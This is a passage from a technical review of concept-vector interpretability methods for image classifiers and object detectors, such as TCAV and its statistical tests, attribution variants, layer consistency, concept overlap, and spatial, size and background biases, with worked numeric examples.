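The test's weakness is that all the runs share the same concept images. Suppose the "concept" images are arbitrary and the difference-of-means vectors are fitted with equally large sets. In a late layer, one vector often gets the same sign for every image, so each run scores 0 or 1. The shared images make the runs tend to agree, and the fraction that score 1 is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. With 500 runs, the test rejects any average score outside roughly 0.45 to 0.55, so it would declare about 90% of these meaningless concepts significant.

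In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) replace the t-test with a permutation test. They shuffle the concept labels among the example images, refit the vector and compute its score, and repeat this 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled fits that score at least as far from neutral as the real one. If 10 of the 500 do, p is 0.02. Each shuffle changes which images are labelled as examples of the concept, so the test includes the variation that the t-test misses.

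They tried both tests on pairs that seemed unrelated, colours for the class "apron" and textures for "great white shark". TCAV found a significant effect in every case, while their own method found none after a correction for the number of tests. Before that correction, their method flagged 13% of the shark results, and 93% when they replaced its permutation test with the t-test, so the permutation test accounted for most of the difference. However, nobody knows whether the network ignores colour in aprons, and some of the "false" positives may be genuine.

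### Checking the score against known behaviour

Kim and colleagues also checked TCAV against a separate measure of what networks relied on. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on sets with different shares of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions, where a network that had relied on the captions should do badly. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the picture's TCAV score was high in all of them. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the share of wrong captions in training, and so did the picture's TCAV score. People asked to judge from heatmaps whether the picture or the caption mattered more were right only 52% of the time, little better than guessing.

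*Cause and Effect* (2021) reports a less favourable result for an AlexNet whose training images never showed a dog with the caption "cat". The attribution of that caption to the class "dog" was positive for every image examined, although the training data give reason to expect a negative one. But the training data don't determine how the network responds to a pairing that is absent from them. Adding the caption to photographs of dogs and observing the output would be a more direct test.

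### What the score leaves out

The TCAV score uses only the sign of each attribution, not its size. In the table above, "striped" and "grassy" both score 0.75, but the average attribution is 0.8 for "striped" and −0.4 for "grassy", because one strong negative attribution for "grassy" outweighs three weak positive ones. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a golf ball, for which "grass" and "dimples" could have the same score even if one contributes far more to the prediction.

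A gradient also describes only tiny changes. For image A, the attribution of "striped" is 1.4, and a step of length 1 raises the output by 1.4, but a step of length 5 leads to the activation (4, 5) and lowers the output by 2. A feature can also have a small gradient despite a strong overall effect, because the output has already levelled off, as Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) note in *SmoothGrad*.

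De Santis and colleagues address both problems with integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a straight path from an all-zero activation to the image's own. For image D, the slope for a₂ is 1 over the first two thirds of the path and −2 over the last third, so its average is 0. Multiplying the average slopes by the activation (1, 3) gives contributions of 1 for a₁ and 0 for a₂. Their sum, 1, equals the difference in output between the image and the all-zero activation. The gradient at image D alone would have made a₂ appear to count strongly against the class.

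The method calculates a concept's contribution by weighting these channel contributions by the concept vector and by a map of where the concept appears. It keeps only positive contributions, so it can't show that a concept counts against a class. The results for different concepts also can't be added up, since concepts such as "car" and "wheel" overlap.

### Moving a finite distance

Pfau and colleagues don't use the gradient at all. They move the activation a chosen distance s along the concept vector, run the rest of the network and record the change in the class's probability p:

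effect = p(a + s v) − p(a), where v has length 1

This accounts for any bends in the output between the two points and measures the size of the effect on each image. Their score for a whole class still counts only the signs of these effects. Using probabilities instead of logits also changes what is measured, because a concept can raise a class's logit but lower its probability if it raises the logits of other classes more.

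To test the method, they trained an Inception-v3 to detect cancer in images of lymph nodes, after increasing the contrast of only the cancerous images. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and recorded how much the prediction changed. In 92% of pairs of images, their measure correctly identified the image whose prediction would change more. TCAV's attribution did so in 45%, no better than guessing. On pictures of clothing with artificial textures, their measure was right for 64% of pairs and TCAV's for 53%.

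The finite distance probably explains little of this gap. Steps of 0.1, 1 and 10 changed the probability by an average of 0.00002, 0.0002 and 0.002, in proportion to their size, as expected if the gradient stayed nearly constant over these distances. Even the smallest step ordered 81% of pairs correctly. A more likely cause is that Pfau and colleagues computed TCAV's value for each image as a cosine similarity. This discards the gradient's length, and with it much of the information about how strongly the prediction for that image responds to the concept. The 45% also comes from the layer where TCAV did worst. In the three deeper layers tested, TCAV ordered 68–70% of pairs correctly, compared with 83–91% for the finite step.

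The weaker result for textures arose instead because changing the texture moved the activations of different images in different directions, so no single vector could represent the change well. The best possible direction reproduced 24–44% of the activation changes for textures, depending on the layer, and 37–84% for image contrast.

The method also requires a step size. Pfau and colleagues recommend one that changes probabilities by 0.001 to 0.1. Another natural choice is the distance between the mean activations of images with and without the concept. Much longer steps may lead to activations that no real image produces, where the output is little guide to the network's normal behaviour.

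### Attribution in object detectors

A classifier produces one set of class scores per image, but an object detector produces one for every box. Mikriukov and colleagues therefore compute one attribution per box, using the gradient of that box's class score. In a picture of three pedestrians, "head" can have a positive attribution for two of them and a negative one for the third. The attribution does not measure how the concept affects the box's position.

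Missed objects need an extra step because they have no box in the output. Detectors first predict many raw boxes, then discard those with low scores. Where several boxes overlap heavily, they keep only the one with the highest score (non-maximum suppression). To explain a miss, the user marks the object with a box, and the method selects the raw box that has the highest IoU with it. Suppose a missed pedestrian fills a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high. A raw box of the same size, shifted sideways by 10 pixels, has an IoU of 3,000 / 5,000 = 0.6. One that covers the whole pedestrian but is twice as wide has an IoU of 4,000 / 8,000 = 0.5. The method would compute the attribution for the first raw box.

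A positive attribution for "head" then means that a stronger head signal would have raised the box's score, but it doesn't prove that a weak head signal caused the miss. The detector may have given the box a high score and still discarded it because it overlapped a higher-scoring box around another pedestrian, so it makes sense to check first which step removed the box.

Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts*, extend the idea to show which pixels matter. They use layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output score backwards and divides it among each unit's inputs in proportion to their contributions. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2. At the chosen layer, the method keeps only the relevance that lies along the concept vector, then continues back to the image.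 The user can start from a single detection, a selection of objects or all positive outputs. In an example with the SSD detector and the concept "wheel", ordinary relevance covered the whole vehicle, while the filtered relevance was concentrated on the wheels.

### Does noise in the gradient matter?

The gradient can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person. To reduce this problem, Smilkov and colleagues proposed SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to several copies of an image and averages their gradients. They found that noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values gave the clearest heatmaps, and that using more than 50 copies brought little further improvement.

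Mikriukov and colleagues used 50 copies and 10% noise to test whether concept attributions depend on such fluctuations. They compared the ordinary attribution with the smoothed one in two ways. Sign agreement is the share of cases in which both have the same sign. Concept attribution deviation (CAD) measures the change in size:

CAD = sum of |ordinary − smoothed| / sum of |ordinary|

If smoothing changes three attributions from 0.8, −0.1 and 0.3 to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.3, two of the three signs agree and CAD is 0.3 / 1.2 = 25%.

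For ResNet-50, they used 500 images of zebras and the concepts stripes, zigzags and dots, which gives 1,500 attributions per layer. For YOLOv5, they used 712 boxes and three body parts, which gives 2,136. The table shows some of the layers:

| Network and layer | Same sign, 3D vectors | CAD, 3D vectors | CAD, 1D vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, first of seven | 1,354 (90%) | 31.3% | 20.7% |
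| ResNet-50, fourth | 1,425 (95%) | 18.0% | 14.4% |
| ResNet-50, sixth | 1,477 (98%) | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| ResNet-50, last | 1,500 (100%) | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| YOLOv5, first of ten | 1,984 (93%) | 27.2% | 24.1% |
| YOLOv5, fifth | 1,953 (91%) | 30.6% | 27.9% |
| YOLOv5, last | 2,106 (99%) | 14.1% | 14.5% |

Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that unstable gradients do little harm overall, but they recommend smoothing in the early layers of large networks. Smoothing requires more than 50 times as much computation. It may not be worthwhile for a TCAV score, because many of the sign changes cancel out. In ResNet-50's first layer, smoothing turned 80 negative attributions positive and 66 positive ones negative, so the share of positive attributions rose only from 48.9% to 49.8%. However, these figures combine three concepts, and the scores of individual concepts may have changed more. A 10% chance of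 a different sign is a bigger problem when explaining a single prediction.

CAD also does not measure error, since nobody has shown that the smoothed attribution is correct. Smilkov and colleagues chose their settings by how the heatmaps looked. Changing the concept in real images, as Pfau and colleagues did with contrast, would show which attribution better predicts the network's response.

The perfect agreement in ResNet-50's last layer may mean very little. With both 1D and 3D vectors, exactly 500 of the attributions there are positive and 1,000 are negative. There are 500 images and three concepts, so one concept probably has positive attributions for every image and the other two have negative ones, though Mikriukov and colleagues don't give the signs for each concept. If so, the sign hardly depends on the image, and adding noise to the image wouldn't be expected to change it.

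A proof by Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) in *E-TCAV* gives a reason to expect this. If only averaging and a linear layer follow the chosen layer, the gradient is the same for every image, so all attributions for a concept are identical and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. The proof doesn't quite apply to the layer that Mikriukov and colleagues used, because that layer is inside the last block and is still followed by a step that replaces negative values with zero. But very little of the network comes after that layer.

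The results of Aslam and colleagues show the same all-or-nothing pattern. They fitted 30 SVM vectors for "necktie" in a ResNet-50 trained to recognize hair colour. At the output of the last block, the TCAV score for "not blond" had a mean of 0.967 and a standard deviation of 0.183, which is what 29 scores of 1 and a single score of 0 would give. In the corresponding layer of an Inception-v3, the mean was 0.533 and the standard deviation 0.507, which matches 16 scores of 1 and 14 of 0. In that layer, the sign of the derivative was the same for every image within a fit but varied almost at random between fits. Refitting the vector therefore tests stability in such layers far better than adding noise to the images.

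## Checking that the vector means what its label says

A stable and accurate vector can still represent something other than its label. For example, a "fox" vector may partly represent grass, or respond mainly to foxes on the left of the image. These faults need separate tests.

### Layers that disagree

Nicolson and colleagues asked whether the vectors for one concept in two layers can have the same effect on the network. Let f be the part of the network between the two layers, a an activation in the earlier layer, and u and v the concept vectors in the earlier and later layer. The vectors are consistent if, for every possible a,

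f(a + u) = f(a) + v

Differentiating both sides gives f′(a + u) = f′(a), so the slope of f must repeat after every step u. Nicolson and colleagues prove that f must then be a linear function plus one that repeats with every step u. CNN layers don't usually have this form. One example is f(a) = max(0, a), which replaces negative values with zero. If u = 1, the step raises the output by 1 from a = 2, by 0.5 from a = −0.5 and by 0 from a = −3, so no single v fits all three.

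This definition is strict because it requires an exact match for every input. In an experiment, the researchers took small steps along the "striped" vectors of two layers in ResNet-50 and measured how far apart the resulting activations were. The vectors matched better than random directions. But an error remained even when the researchers optimized the second vector to match the first, so the two layers seem to represent related but different versions of the concept.

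This may be why TCAV scores can conflict between layers, as they did for "cross" in an earlier example. In one late layer of ResNet-50, "striped" raised the outputs for "tiger" and "leopard", while earlier layers showed no effect. To measure how common such conflicts are, Nicolson and colleagues compute

agreement = |2 × (share of layers with a score above neutral) − 1|

The result is 1 if all layers lie on the same side of neutral and 0 if they split evenly. Over eight layers of ResNet-50, 16 concepts and six classes, the mean was 0.868, which corresponds to about 7.5 of the eight layers agreeing. Tossing a coin for each layer would give a mean of 0.27. However, 14% of the combinations scored 0.5 or less. For a small CNN trained on Elements, a dataset of computer-drawn shapes, the mean was 0.841 and 23% scored 0.5 or less. Conflicts between layers are uncommon, but still too frequent to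 rely on one layer. Neighbouring layers also share much of their information, so agreement among eight layers is weaker evidence than agreement among eight independent tests.

### Can merging the layers solve the problem?

He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, propose to remove the disagreement by merging the vectors from all layers into one:

1. For each layer, a small network learns to compress that layer's concept vectors to a common length and to restore them afterwards.
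2. A second network learns to move the compressed vectors for the same concept closer together, and away from vectors fitted to random images.
3. A third network merges the results into one global vector. The restoring half of each network from step 1 then turns this vector back into one for its own layer.

The third network minimizes two quantities. One is the variance of the TCAV scores across layers, and the other is the difference between the restored vectors and those that went into the merger. By default, the variance has three times the weight. These are the results for the class "zebra" in GoogLeNet, where the spread is the standard deviation across layers:

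| Concept | Mean score before | Spread before | Mean score after | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| striped | 0.783 | 0.185 | 0.699 | 0.042 |
| zigzagged | 0.647 | 0.232 | 0.503 | 0.027 |
| dotted | 0.463 | 0.218 | 0.373 | 0.019 |

The smaller spread comes mainly from the merging method, which minimizes this quantity, so it isn't evidence about GoogLeNet. Tests by He and colleagues with other settings support this reading. The spread for "striped" was 0.172 when both quantities had equal weight, and 0.192 when the variance had a third of the weight of the other quantity. Both are close to the 0.185 of ordinary TCAV. When the researchers dropped the requirement to preserve the original vectors, the scores in all layers collapsed to about 0.5, so the layers agreed but the scores no longer contained any information about the concept.

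A test with manipulated images is more independent. For this test, He and colleagues altered the examples of "dotted" to raise the concept's score for "zebra" in one layer. The ordinary score in that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the merged score rose only from 0.38 to 0.49. Merging usefully weakens the effect of an attack on a single layer, but the result doesn't show that the merged vector has the right meaning.

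A better way to handle disagreement between layers is to test each one with a concept whose effect is known. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used "dog", because 117 of ResNet-50's 1,000 classes are dog breeds. On pictures of dogs, a step along the "dog" vector raised the outputs for dog breeds about 70% of the time, and most other outputs about half the time. Several late layers showed no clear peak for dog breeds, although concepts are usually easy to detect in late layers. Researchers can leave out such layers instead of forcing them to agree.

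### Overlap with other concepts

Concepts that often occur together tend to have similar vectors. Nicolson and colleagues showed this with three versions of the Elements dataset, in which every image contains four objects that each have a colour, a shape and a texture. In the first version, all combinations were equally likely, and the vectors for "red" and "triangle" were not positively associated. In the second, only triangles could be red, and the cosine similarity was slightly positive. In the third, all triangles were red and all red objects were triangles, and the two vectors were almost as similar as vectors from repeated fits of one concept.

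The overlap also affected TCAV scores. For the class "striped triangle", only "striped" and "triangle" scored high in the first version, but "red" did too in the second. The network recognized all 2,374 test images with a striped triangle, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that the network uses red, and call the score misleading. But every red object in the second version is a triangle, so the network could treat red as extra evidence for a triangle and still recognize blue triangles by their shape. Recolouring a blue striped triangle in red and measuring the change in output would show whether the network uses red.

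Nicolson and colleagues also found negative cosines between concepts that exclude each other, such as red, green and blue, and suggest that the network has learned to represent red as "not green and not blue". The choice of negative examples could produce the same result. Suppose the network represents the three colours by the perpendicular directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Random images contain all three equally often, so their average is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Subtracting this average from each colour's direction gives (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) for red and (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3) for green, and the cosine of these two vectors is −0.5. With six colours, the same calculation gives −0.2, and Nicolson and colleagues found weaker negative cosines in a version with six colours. A negative cosine therefore doesn't prove that the network treats two concepts as opposites.

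In photographs, a vector can overlap with features that nobody has labelled. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues fitted one vector to images of an object and another to the first vector's false positives, which don't contain the object. The mean cosine between the two was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet". The 0.62 probably exaggerates the problem, because both fits used the same negatives and the first vector had selected the positives for the second. They also subtracted from the "car" vector the part it shared with its false-positive counterpart. Synthetic images generated to match the remaining vector showed much less road and vegetation. But this subtraction can also remove features of the car itself if the two vectors share them.

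Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, fit all the vectors together and penalize any overlap between them:

loss = ordinary loss + α × sum of squared cosines over all pairs of different concepts

The ordinary loss leads to the difference of means. To see how the penalty can help, suppose that "necktie" adds (1, 0) to an activation and "beard" adds (0, 1). If beards are 50 percentage points more common in images with a necktie than in images without one, and the same is true of neckties in images with and without a beard, the differences of means are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), which have a cosine of 0.8. Rotating them apart by equal angles until they are perpendicular gives the true directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1).

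The penalty works only if the true directions are perpendicular. Beards and moustaches may well share features in the network, and the penalty would then push correct vectors apart. A very large α would probably produce arbitrary perpendicular directions, as Erogullari and colleagues note. They therefore recommend stopping the fit when the vectors start getting worse at separating images that contain their concepts from images that don't. They also describe a version that penalizes chosen pairs more strongly than others.

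The tests of the method used photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes and images of artificial birds, where 70% of the birds with a given beak also had a particular tail. In both VGG16 and ResNet-18, the vectors became almost perpendicular to each other and still separated their concepts nearly as well as before. Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a vector's direction is right, so the small loss of accuracy is only weak evidence that the new vectors are correct. A stronger test is to add a concept to an image and check which other attributes change. In an example with an image generator, the original "necktie" vector also added a moustache, while the new one added only the necktie.

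### Dependence on position

A 3D vector may represent a concept only in a certain part of the image. To detect this, Nicolson and colleagues compute the length of the weights at each position, called the spatial norm:

spatial norm at one position = √(sum of the squared weights of all channels there)

For weights of 0.3 and −0.4, the norm is 0.5. A plain sum would give −0.1 because the weights partly cancel, even though both can affect the result. Positions with a norm near zero contribute almost nothing to a TCAV score.

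In the melanoma network, the vector for "dark corners" had its largest norms in the corners, at least in the earlier layers. The vector for "dark borders" had its largest norms only at the top, which suggested a bias in the example images. Nicolson and colleagues refitted the vector after randomly flipping the examples horizontally and vertically. Accuracy improved, but the norms remained almost as uneven, so the network itself may represent dark borders asymmetrically.

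A single 3D vector can also give some positions more weight than others by chance, a problem that a 1D vector avoids. For "striped" in ResNet-50, the norms formed a different uneven pattern in every fit, and only their average over many fits was even.

A network can also learn where a concept appears. Nicolson and colleagues trained a CNN on classes such as "striped triangles on the left" and fitted separate vectors to stripes on the left and stripes on the right. For this class, the left vector had a high TCAV score, while the right vector often scored no differently from random vectors. Fitting vectors to specific positions can therefore show whether a network's response to a concept depends on where it appears.

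Spatial norms describe only the vector. To see which parts of an image produce its score, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues multiply the weights by the activations at each position, sum the products for that position, and add an equal share of the constant b. The values at all positions then sum to the image's score. For "building", the resulting maps often highlighted the upper corners of the image. The researchers suspect that the score depended on these corners because they help show whether a photograph was taken outdoors. The effect was much weaker with 1D vectors.

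### Object size

A "leg" vector fitted mostly to people close to the camera might miss the legs of distant pedestrians. *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (Schwalbe, 2021) looked for this size bias in AlexNet, VGG16 and Mask R-CNN, using MS COCO examples of the concepts leg, arm, foot, hand and eye.

The dataset doesn't include people's distance from the camera, so Schwalbe estimated each person's height in the image from the distances between marked points such as the knee and ankle. When there were several estimates, Schwalbe used the largest, because limbs that point towards the camera look shorter than they are. The main groups were "far" (20–38% of the image size), "middle" (38–71%) and "close" (71–133%, where part of the body lies outside the image). Each contained more than 10,000 training examples and 300 test examples of every body part.

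Schwalbe then ran three comparisons:

- Vectors fitted to people of all sizes had different IoUs for the three groups, but the differences were no larger than Schwalbe expected from the measure itself.
- In AlexNet and VGG16, vectors fitted to only one group sometimes did worse on that same group than vectors fitted to everyone. The network must therefore use some of the same features for different sizes.
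- In the best layers, the vectors for single groups had a cosine similarity of more than 0.7 with the overall vector. The "far" vectors differed most.

Schwalbe concludes that these networks represent body parts mostly independently of size. The first comparison is the weakest support for this, because the same error lowers IoU more for small objects. Shifting an otherwise perfect mask sideways by one pixel gives an IoU of 0.82 for a square of 10 × 10 pixels and 0.95 for one of 40 × 40. Schwalbe did not correct for this, so a moderate bias could go unnoticed. The cosines are also somewhat inflated, because the overall vector was fitted partly to the same examples as each group's vector.

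A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so the vectors may still encode features specific to one size. This is compatible with the finding that local vectors for "car" formed separate clusters for near and distant cars. Fitting one vector to objects of all sizes is a sensible default, as long as researchers also test it on each size separately.

### Background

A vector fitted to marked regions learns to separate an object from whatever surrounds it in the examples. Schwalbe and colleagues tested how much the surroundings matter for 20 concepts from Pascal VOC and 50 from ImageNetS50. They used seven networks: VGG16, MobileNetV3, EfficientNet, YOLOv5, DETR and two vision transformers, ViT and SWIN. After cutting out each object along its mask, they replaced the background in one of three ways:

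- with a random photograph from Places205, a large collection of scenes
- with a patchwork of eight irregular cells, each filled with a piece of a scene photograph
- with an artificial scene from an image generator, on themes such as jungle, desert or outer space

They excluded backgrounds if the object was among a classifier's top five predictions for the scene. Otherwise, a chair pasted into a dining room might share the image with unlabelled chairs.

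In the first test, Schwalbe and colleagues fitted vectors to the original images and measured their IoU on objects pasted into ten kinds of scene. The table shows the percentage change compared with the same objects on arbitrary backgrounds. The figures are for Net2Vec vectors in late layers, averaged over the seven networks:

| Concept | Engine rooms | Water | Open land | Roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
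| boat | −37.9 | +14.0 | +21.1 | −10.9 |
| car | −27.5 | +5.4 | +10.3 | −6.8 |
| street sign | −19.7 | +9.1 | +8.3 | −9.7 |
| cow | −17.9 | +6.1 | +5.4 | +0.2 |
| red fox | −15.4 | +3.7 | +2.7 | −0.9 |
| cat | −0.3 | −1.1 | −4.2 | +2.1 |

The boat vectors' IoU rises on water, probably because plain surroundings make any object easier to outline, rather than because the vectors rely on water. It rises even more on open land, where boats are rare. Engine rooms, with their many pipes and edges, lower the IoU of almost every concept. A bias specific to one concept can therefore be seen only by comparing that concept with others on the same background. "Cat" is a clearer case of such a bias, as its IoU rises by 8.4% in indoor scenes, while that of "cow" falls by 19.1% and that of "horse" by 12.5%.

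Schwalbe and colleagues' tables hardly support their warning that concept vectors work less well for animals on roads, which could hide a danger for automated driving. The IoU for "red fox" falls by only 0.9% on roads with Net2Vec and by 2.4% with averaged local vectors. With ten test images of foxes, such small changes could be due to chance. For the six animals in Pascal VOC, the Net2Vec changes range from −2.0% to +2.1% and average about zero. Roads lower the IoU for 15 of the 20 Pascal concepts, but the larger losses are for boats, bottles and cars. The IoU for "red fox" falls much more indoors, by at least 10%.

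#### Is the bias in the examples or in the network?

A drop in IoU can come from the example images or from the network's representation. Schwalbe and colleagues test which by refitting the vector to objects on random backgrounds. If the drop disappears, the original examples caused it; otherwise, the network may be the cause.

A layer with two channels shows the difference. Suppose that a fox has the activation (3, 3), grass (0, 3) and asphalt (3, 0). If all the examples show foxes on grass, the difference of means is (3, 0). Replacing half of the grass with asphalt changes the average background to (1.5, 1.5), and the vector becomes (1.5, 1.5):

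| Examples | Score of fox | Score of grass | Score of asphalt |
|---|---|---|---|
| foxes on grass | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| foxes on grass and asphalt | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The first vector can't separate a fox from the road, but the second can with any cut-off between 4.5 and 9. The bias was therefore in the examples. If the network gave asphalt the same activation as a fox, (3, 3), no choice of examples would produce a vector that separates them.

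Refitting the vectors on images with replaced backgrounds changed their directions considerably. The new vectors had a higher IoU on images with random backgrounds and lost little or nothing on the original images. Some of the gain may come from fitting to the sharp edges of pasted objects, which also appear in the test images, but a vector that relied mainly on such edges should have done worse on the original photographs. The concepts that improved most included "cow", "dog" and "dining table". The IoU for "dining table" had varied little between backgrounds before refitting, so testing on new backgrounds without refitting can miss a bias.

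A weakness that remains after refitting doesn't prove that the network is biased. The background may contain unlabelled examples of the concept, or the activation map may be too coarse to outline the object. Schwalbe and colleagues leave open whether the biases they found lead to wrong predictions.

The test is cheap. One new background per image worked about as well as 32, and the patchwork was no better overall than simple pasting. The effects were similar at all depths, so one late layer is enough. The IoU itself did depend on depth:

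| Method | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net2Vec | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Averaged local vectors | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

The averaged local vectors came out ahead, which is surprising because Mikriukov and colleagues had found them worse than Net2Vec in all 17 layers they tested. The two studies used different losses and numbers of examples, which may explain the reversal.

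### Is the concept in the image, and in the right place?

*Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) tested explanations of single images. It used a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which computes a score for each concept vector and predicts the class from these scores with a linear classifier. A concept's contribution to a class is its score multiplied by its classifier weight for that class. The model used a ResNet-18, 112 concepts and photographs of 200 bird species.

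The first measure is how often the most important concept is actually present, according to the labels. The answer depends on how the researchers rank the concepts:

| Ranking | All test images | Correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|
| by score | 84.3% | 85.4% |
| by weight | 39.2% | 48.5% |
| by score × weight | 49.3% | 55.4% |

Aysel and colleagues focus on the last row, because the product determines the prediction. They conclude that even the most important concept is often missing from the image. For example, the top concept for an American redstart was "white throat", although the bird's throat is black.

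However, a concept's absence can be a legitimate reason for a prediction. If "white throat" has a score of −3 and a weight of −2 for the redstart, it contributes +6, because lacking a white throat counts in favour of the species. The measure treats this as an error. Labelling the contribution "no white throat" would make the explanation more accurate, and counting only concepts with positive scores and weights would make the test fairer. The scores also leave out the constant b, so zero isn't the boundary between presence and absence. The high figure in the first row suggests that the vectors themselves detect concepts fairly well.

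The second measure is whether the vector responds in the right place. Aysel and colleagues apply the vector at every position of the last map and mark the most active part of the image. They then check whether it contains the labelled centre of the relevant body part, such as the beak. An area of the same size chosen at random provides a baseline:

| Share of the image marked | Random area | Most important concept |
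|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 1/4 | 25% | 33.4% |
| 1/2 | 50% | 59.0% |

The vectors are only slightly better than chance, and even that difference could come from locating the bird without distinguishing its parts. For example, one map for "grey leg" covered the whole body of a nuthatch.

This result is less surprising given how the researchers fitted the vectors. They used labels for whole images and averaged each channel over all positions, so the fit did not depend on where a vector responded. Many attributes also occur together in the same species, so a vector for leg colour can rely on the plumage.

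Vectors fitted to concept masks should match their labels better than vectors fitted to whole images. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that their mask-based "car" vector responded to shiny metal across the whole car, while the one fitted to whole images responded more to wheels and the road. When they compared fitting methods, using masks and applying the same weights at every position each consistently brought the vectors closer to the intended concepts.

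## Comparing layers of different networks by their concepts

Two networks may both have a vector for "head", but comparing them directly makes no sense, because each vector belongs to the feature space of its own layer. If one layer has 256 channels and the other has 512, the vectors don't have the same number of entries. Comparing them directly still makes no sense if the layers have the same number of channels, because the order of a layer's channels is arbitrary.

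Suppose someone copies the network with the made-up two-channel layer, swaps the two channels in the copy, and adjusts the next layer's weights to match. The copy gives the same output as the original for every image, but the vector that isolates the wheel changes from (1, −1) to (−1, 1):

| Content | Activation in original | Score along (1, −1) | Activation in copy | Score along (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
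| head | (3, 3) | 0 | (3, 3) | 0 |
| wheel | (3, 0) | 3 | (0, 3) | 3 |
| leaf | (0, 3) | −3 | (3, 0) | −3 |
| background | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The two vectors for "wheel" have a cosine similarity of −1, as if they were opposites, yet they give every position the same score. Researchers can therefore compare the scores instead of the vectors. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) takes a related approach to whole layers. It gives each network the same images, measures how similar the images are to one another within each network, and compares those similarities between networks. *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs* (Mikriukov and colleagues) compares responses to individual concepts, with one measure for mined concepts and another for concepts the researcher chose.

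### Unsupervised concept similarity

The first measure, unsupervised concept similarity (UCS), tests whether two mined concepts mark the same parts of the same images:

1. Mine a few concepts in each layer with ICE, the factorisation method described earlier.
2. For each test image, compute a map of each concept's scores and rescale the map to run from 0 to 1.
3. Enlarge all maps to the same size and mark the area above a cut-off.
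4. For concept i in one layer and concept j in the other, compute the IoU of the two masks in each image and average it over all N images:

UCS(i, j) = (1 / N) × sum over images of IoU(mask of i, mask of j)

Here is an example with two images of four positions each and a cut-off of 0.25:

| Image | Network | Scores | Rescaled | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 8, 4, 1, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0.125, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
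| 1 | B | 10, 1, 4, 0 | 1, 0.1, 0.4, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 | A | 0, 5, 5, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0.2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| 2 | B | 0, 4, 2, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

In image 1, the masks share one of the three marked positions, so the IoU is 0.33. In image 2, the masks are identical, so the IoU is 1. The UCS is therefore (0.33 + 1) / 2 = 0.67. The UCS depends on the cut-off. The same scores give 0.83 with a cut-off of 0.05, and 0.75 with a cut-off of 0.45.

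The rescaling sets the highest score in each map to 1, however low it was, so a "leg" concept will usually mark some region even in a portrait without legs. UCS therefore partly compares the regions two concepts mark in images that contain neither.

### Supervised feature space similarity

The second measure, supervised feature space similarity (SFSS), starts from labelled examples. In each layer, researchers fit a 1D vector for every concept. They then average each test image's activation map over positions and compute the cosine similarity between the result and the vector. This gives one series of cosines per layer. The Pearson correlation of two series is 1 if one is a rising linear function of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. SFSS is the average correlation over all M concepts:

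SFSS(u, v) = (1 / M) × sum over concepts of correlation(cosines in layer u, cosines in layer v)

The two layers can have different numbers of channels. Suppose that the vector for "head" is (1, 0) in network A and (0, 0, 1) in network B:

| Image | Activation in A | Cosine in A | Activation in B | Cosine in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 3) | 0.8 | (1, 2, 2) | 0.67 |
| 2 | (3, 4) | 0.6 | (2, 2, 1) | 0.33 |
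| 3 | (0, 5) | 0 | (3, 4, 0) | 0 |

The correlation for "head" is 0.96. If a second concept has a correlation of 0.40, the SFSS is 0.68. Mikriukov and colleagues describe the measure as a comparison of rankings, but Pearson's correlation also depends on the spacing between the values. Spearman's rank correlation, which they suggest as an alternative, would be 1 for "head" because both networks put the images in the same order.

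The correlation doesn't depend on the size of the response. If all of B's cosines were a hundred times smaller, the correlation would still be 0.96, so a layer that barely responds to a concept can correlate strongly with one that detects it well. The measure also uses no labels for the test images, so a high score means only that two vectors respond to the same images, whatever those images have in common.

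Neither measure tests whether one layer's activations could be converted into the other's. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, call such conversion translation and distinguish it from concept consistency, in which concepts match one to one. In their experiments, training sparse autoencoders to achieve one didn't reliably achieve the other. UCS is used to find one-to-one matches, while SFSS covers only the few directions the researcher chose. A high SFSS for three body parts therefore doesn't show how similar the rest of the two feature spaces is.

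### The three-detector study

Mikriukov and colleagues applied both measures to three object detectors. Each detector has a different backbone, the part that extracts features from the image. YOLOv5s uses a version of DarkNet, SSD uses VGG, and Faster R-CNN uses MobileNetV3. All three were trained on MS COCO.

For UCS, the researchers used two sets of images. CelebA contains 202,599 similar photographs of celebrities' faces. They took 100 of these for mining and 100 for testing, with five concepts per layer. They also took 300 images for mining and 100 for testing from MS COCO, which shows people in many settings, with ten concepts per layer. The cut-off for the masks was 0.25.

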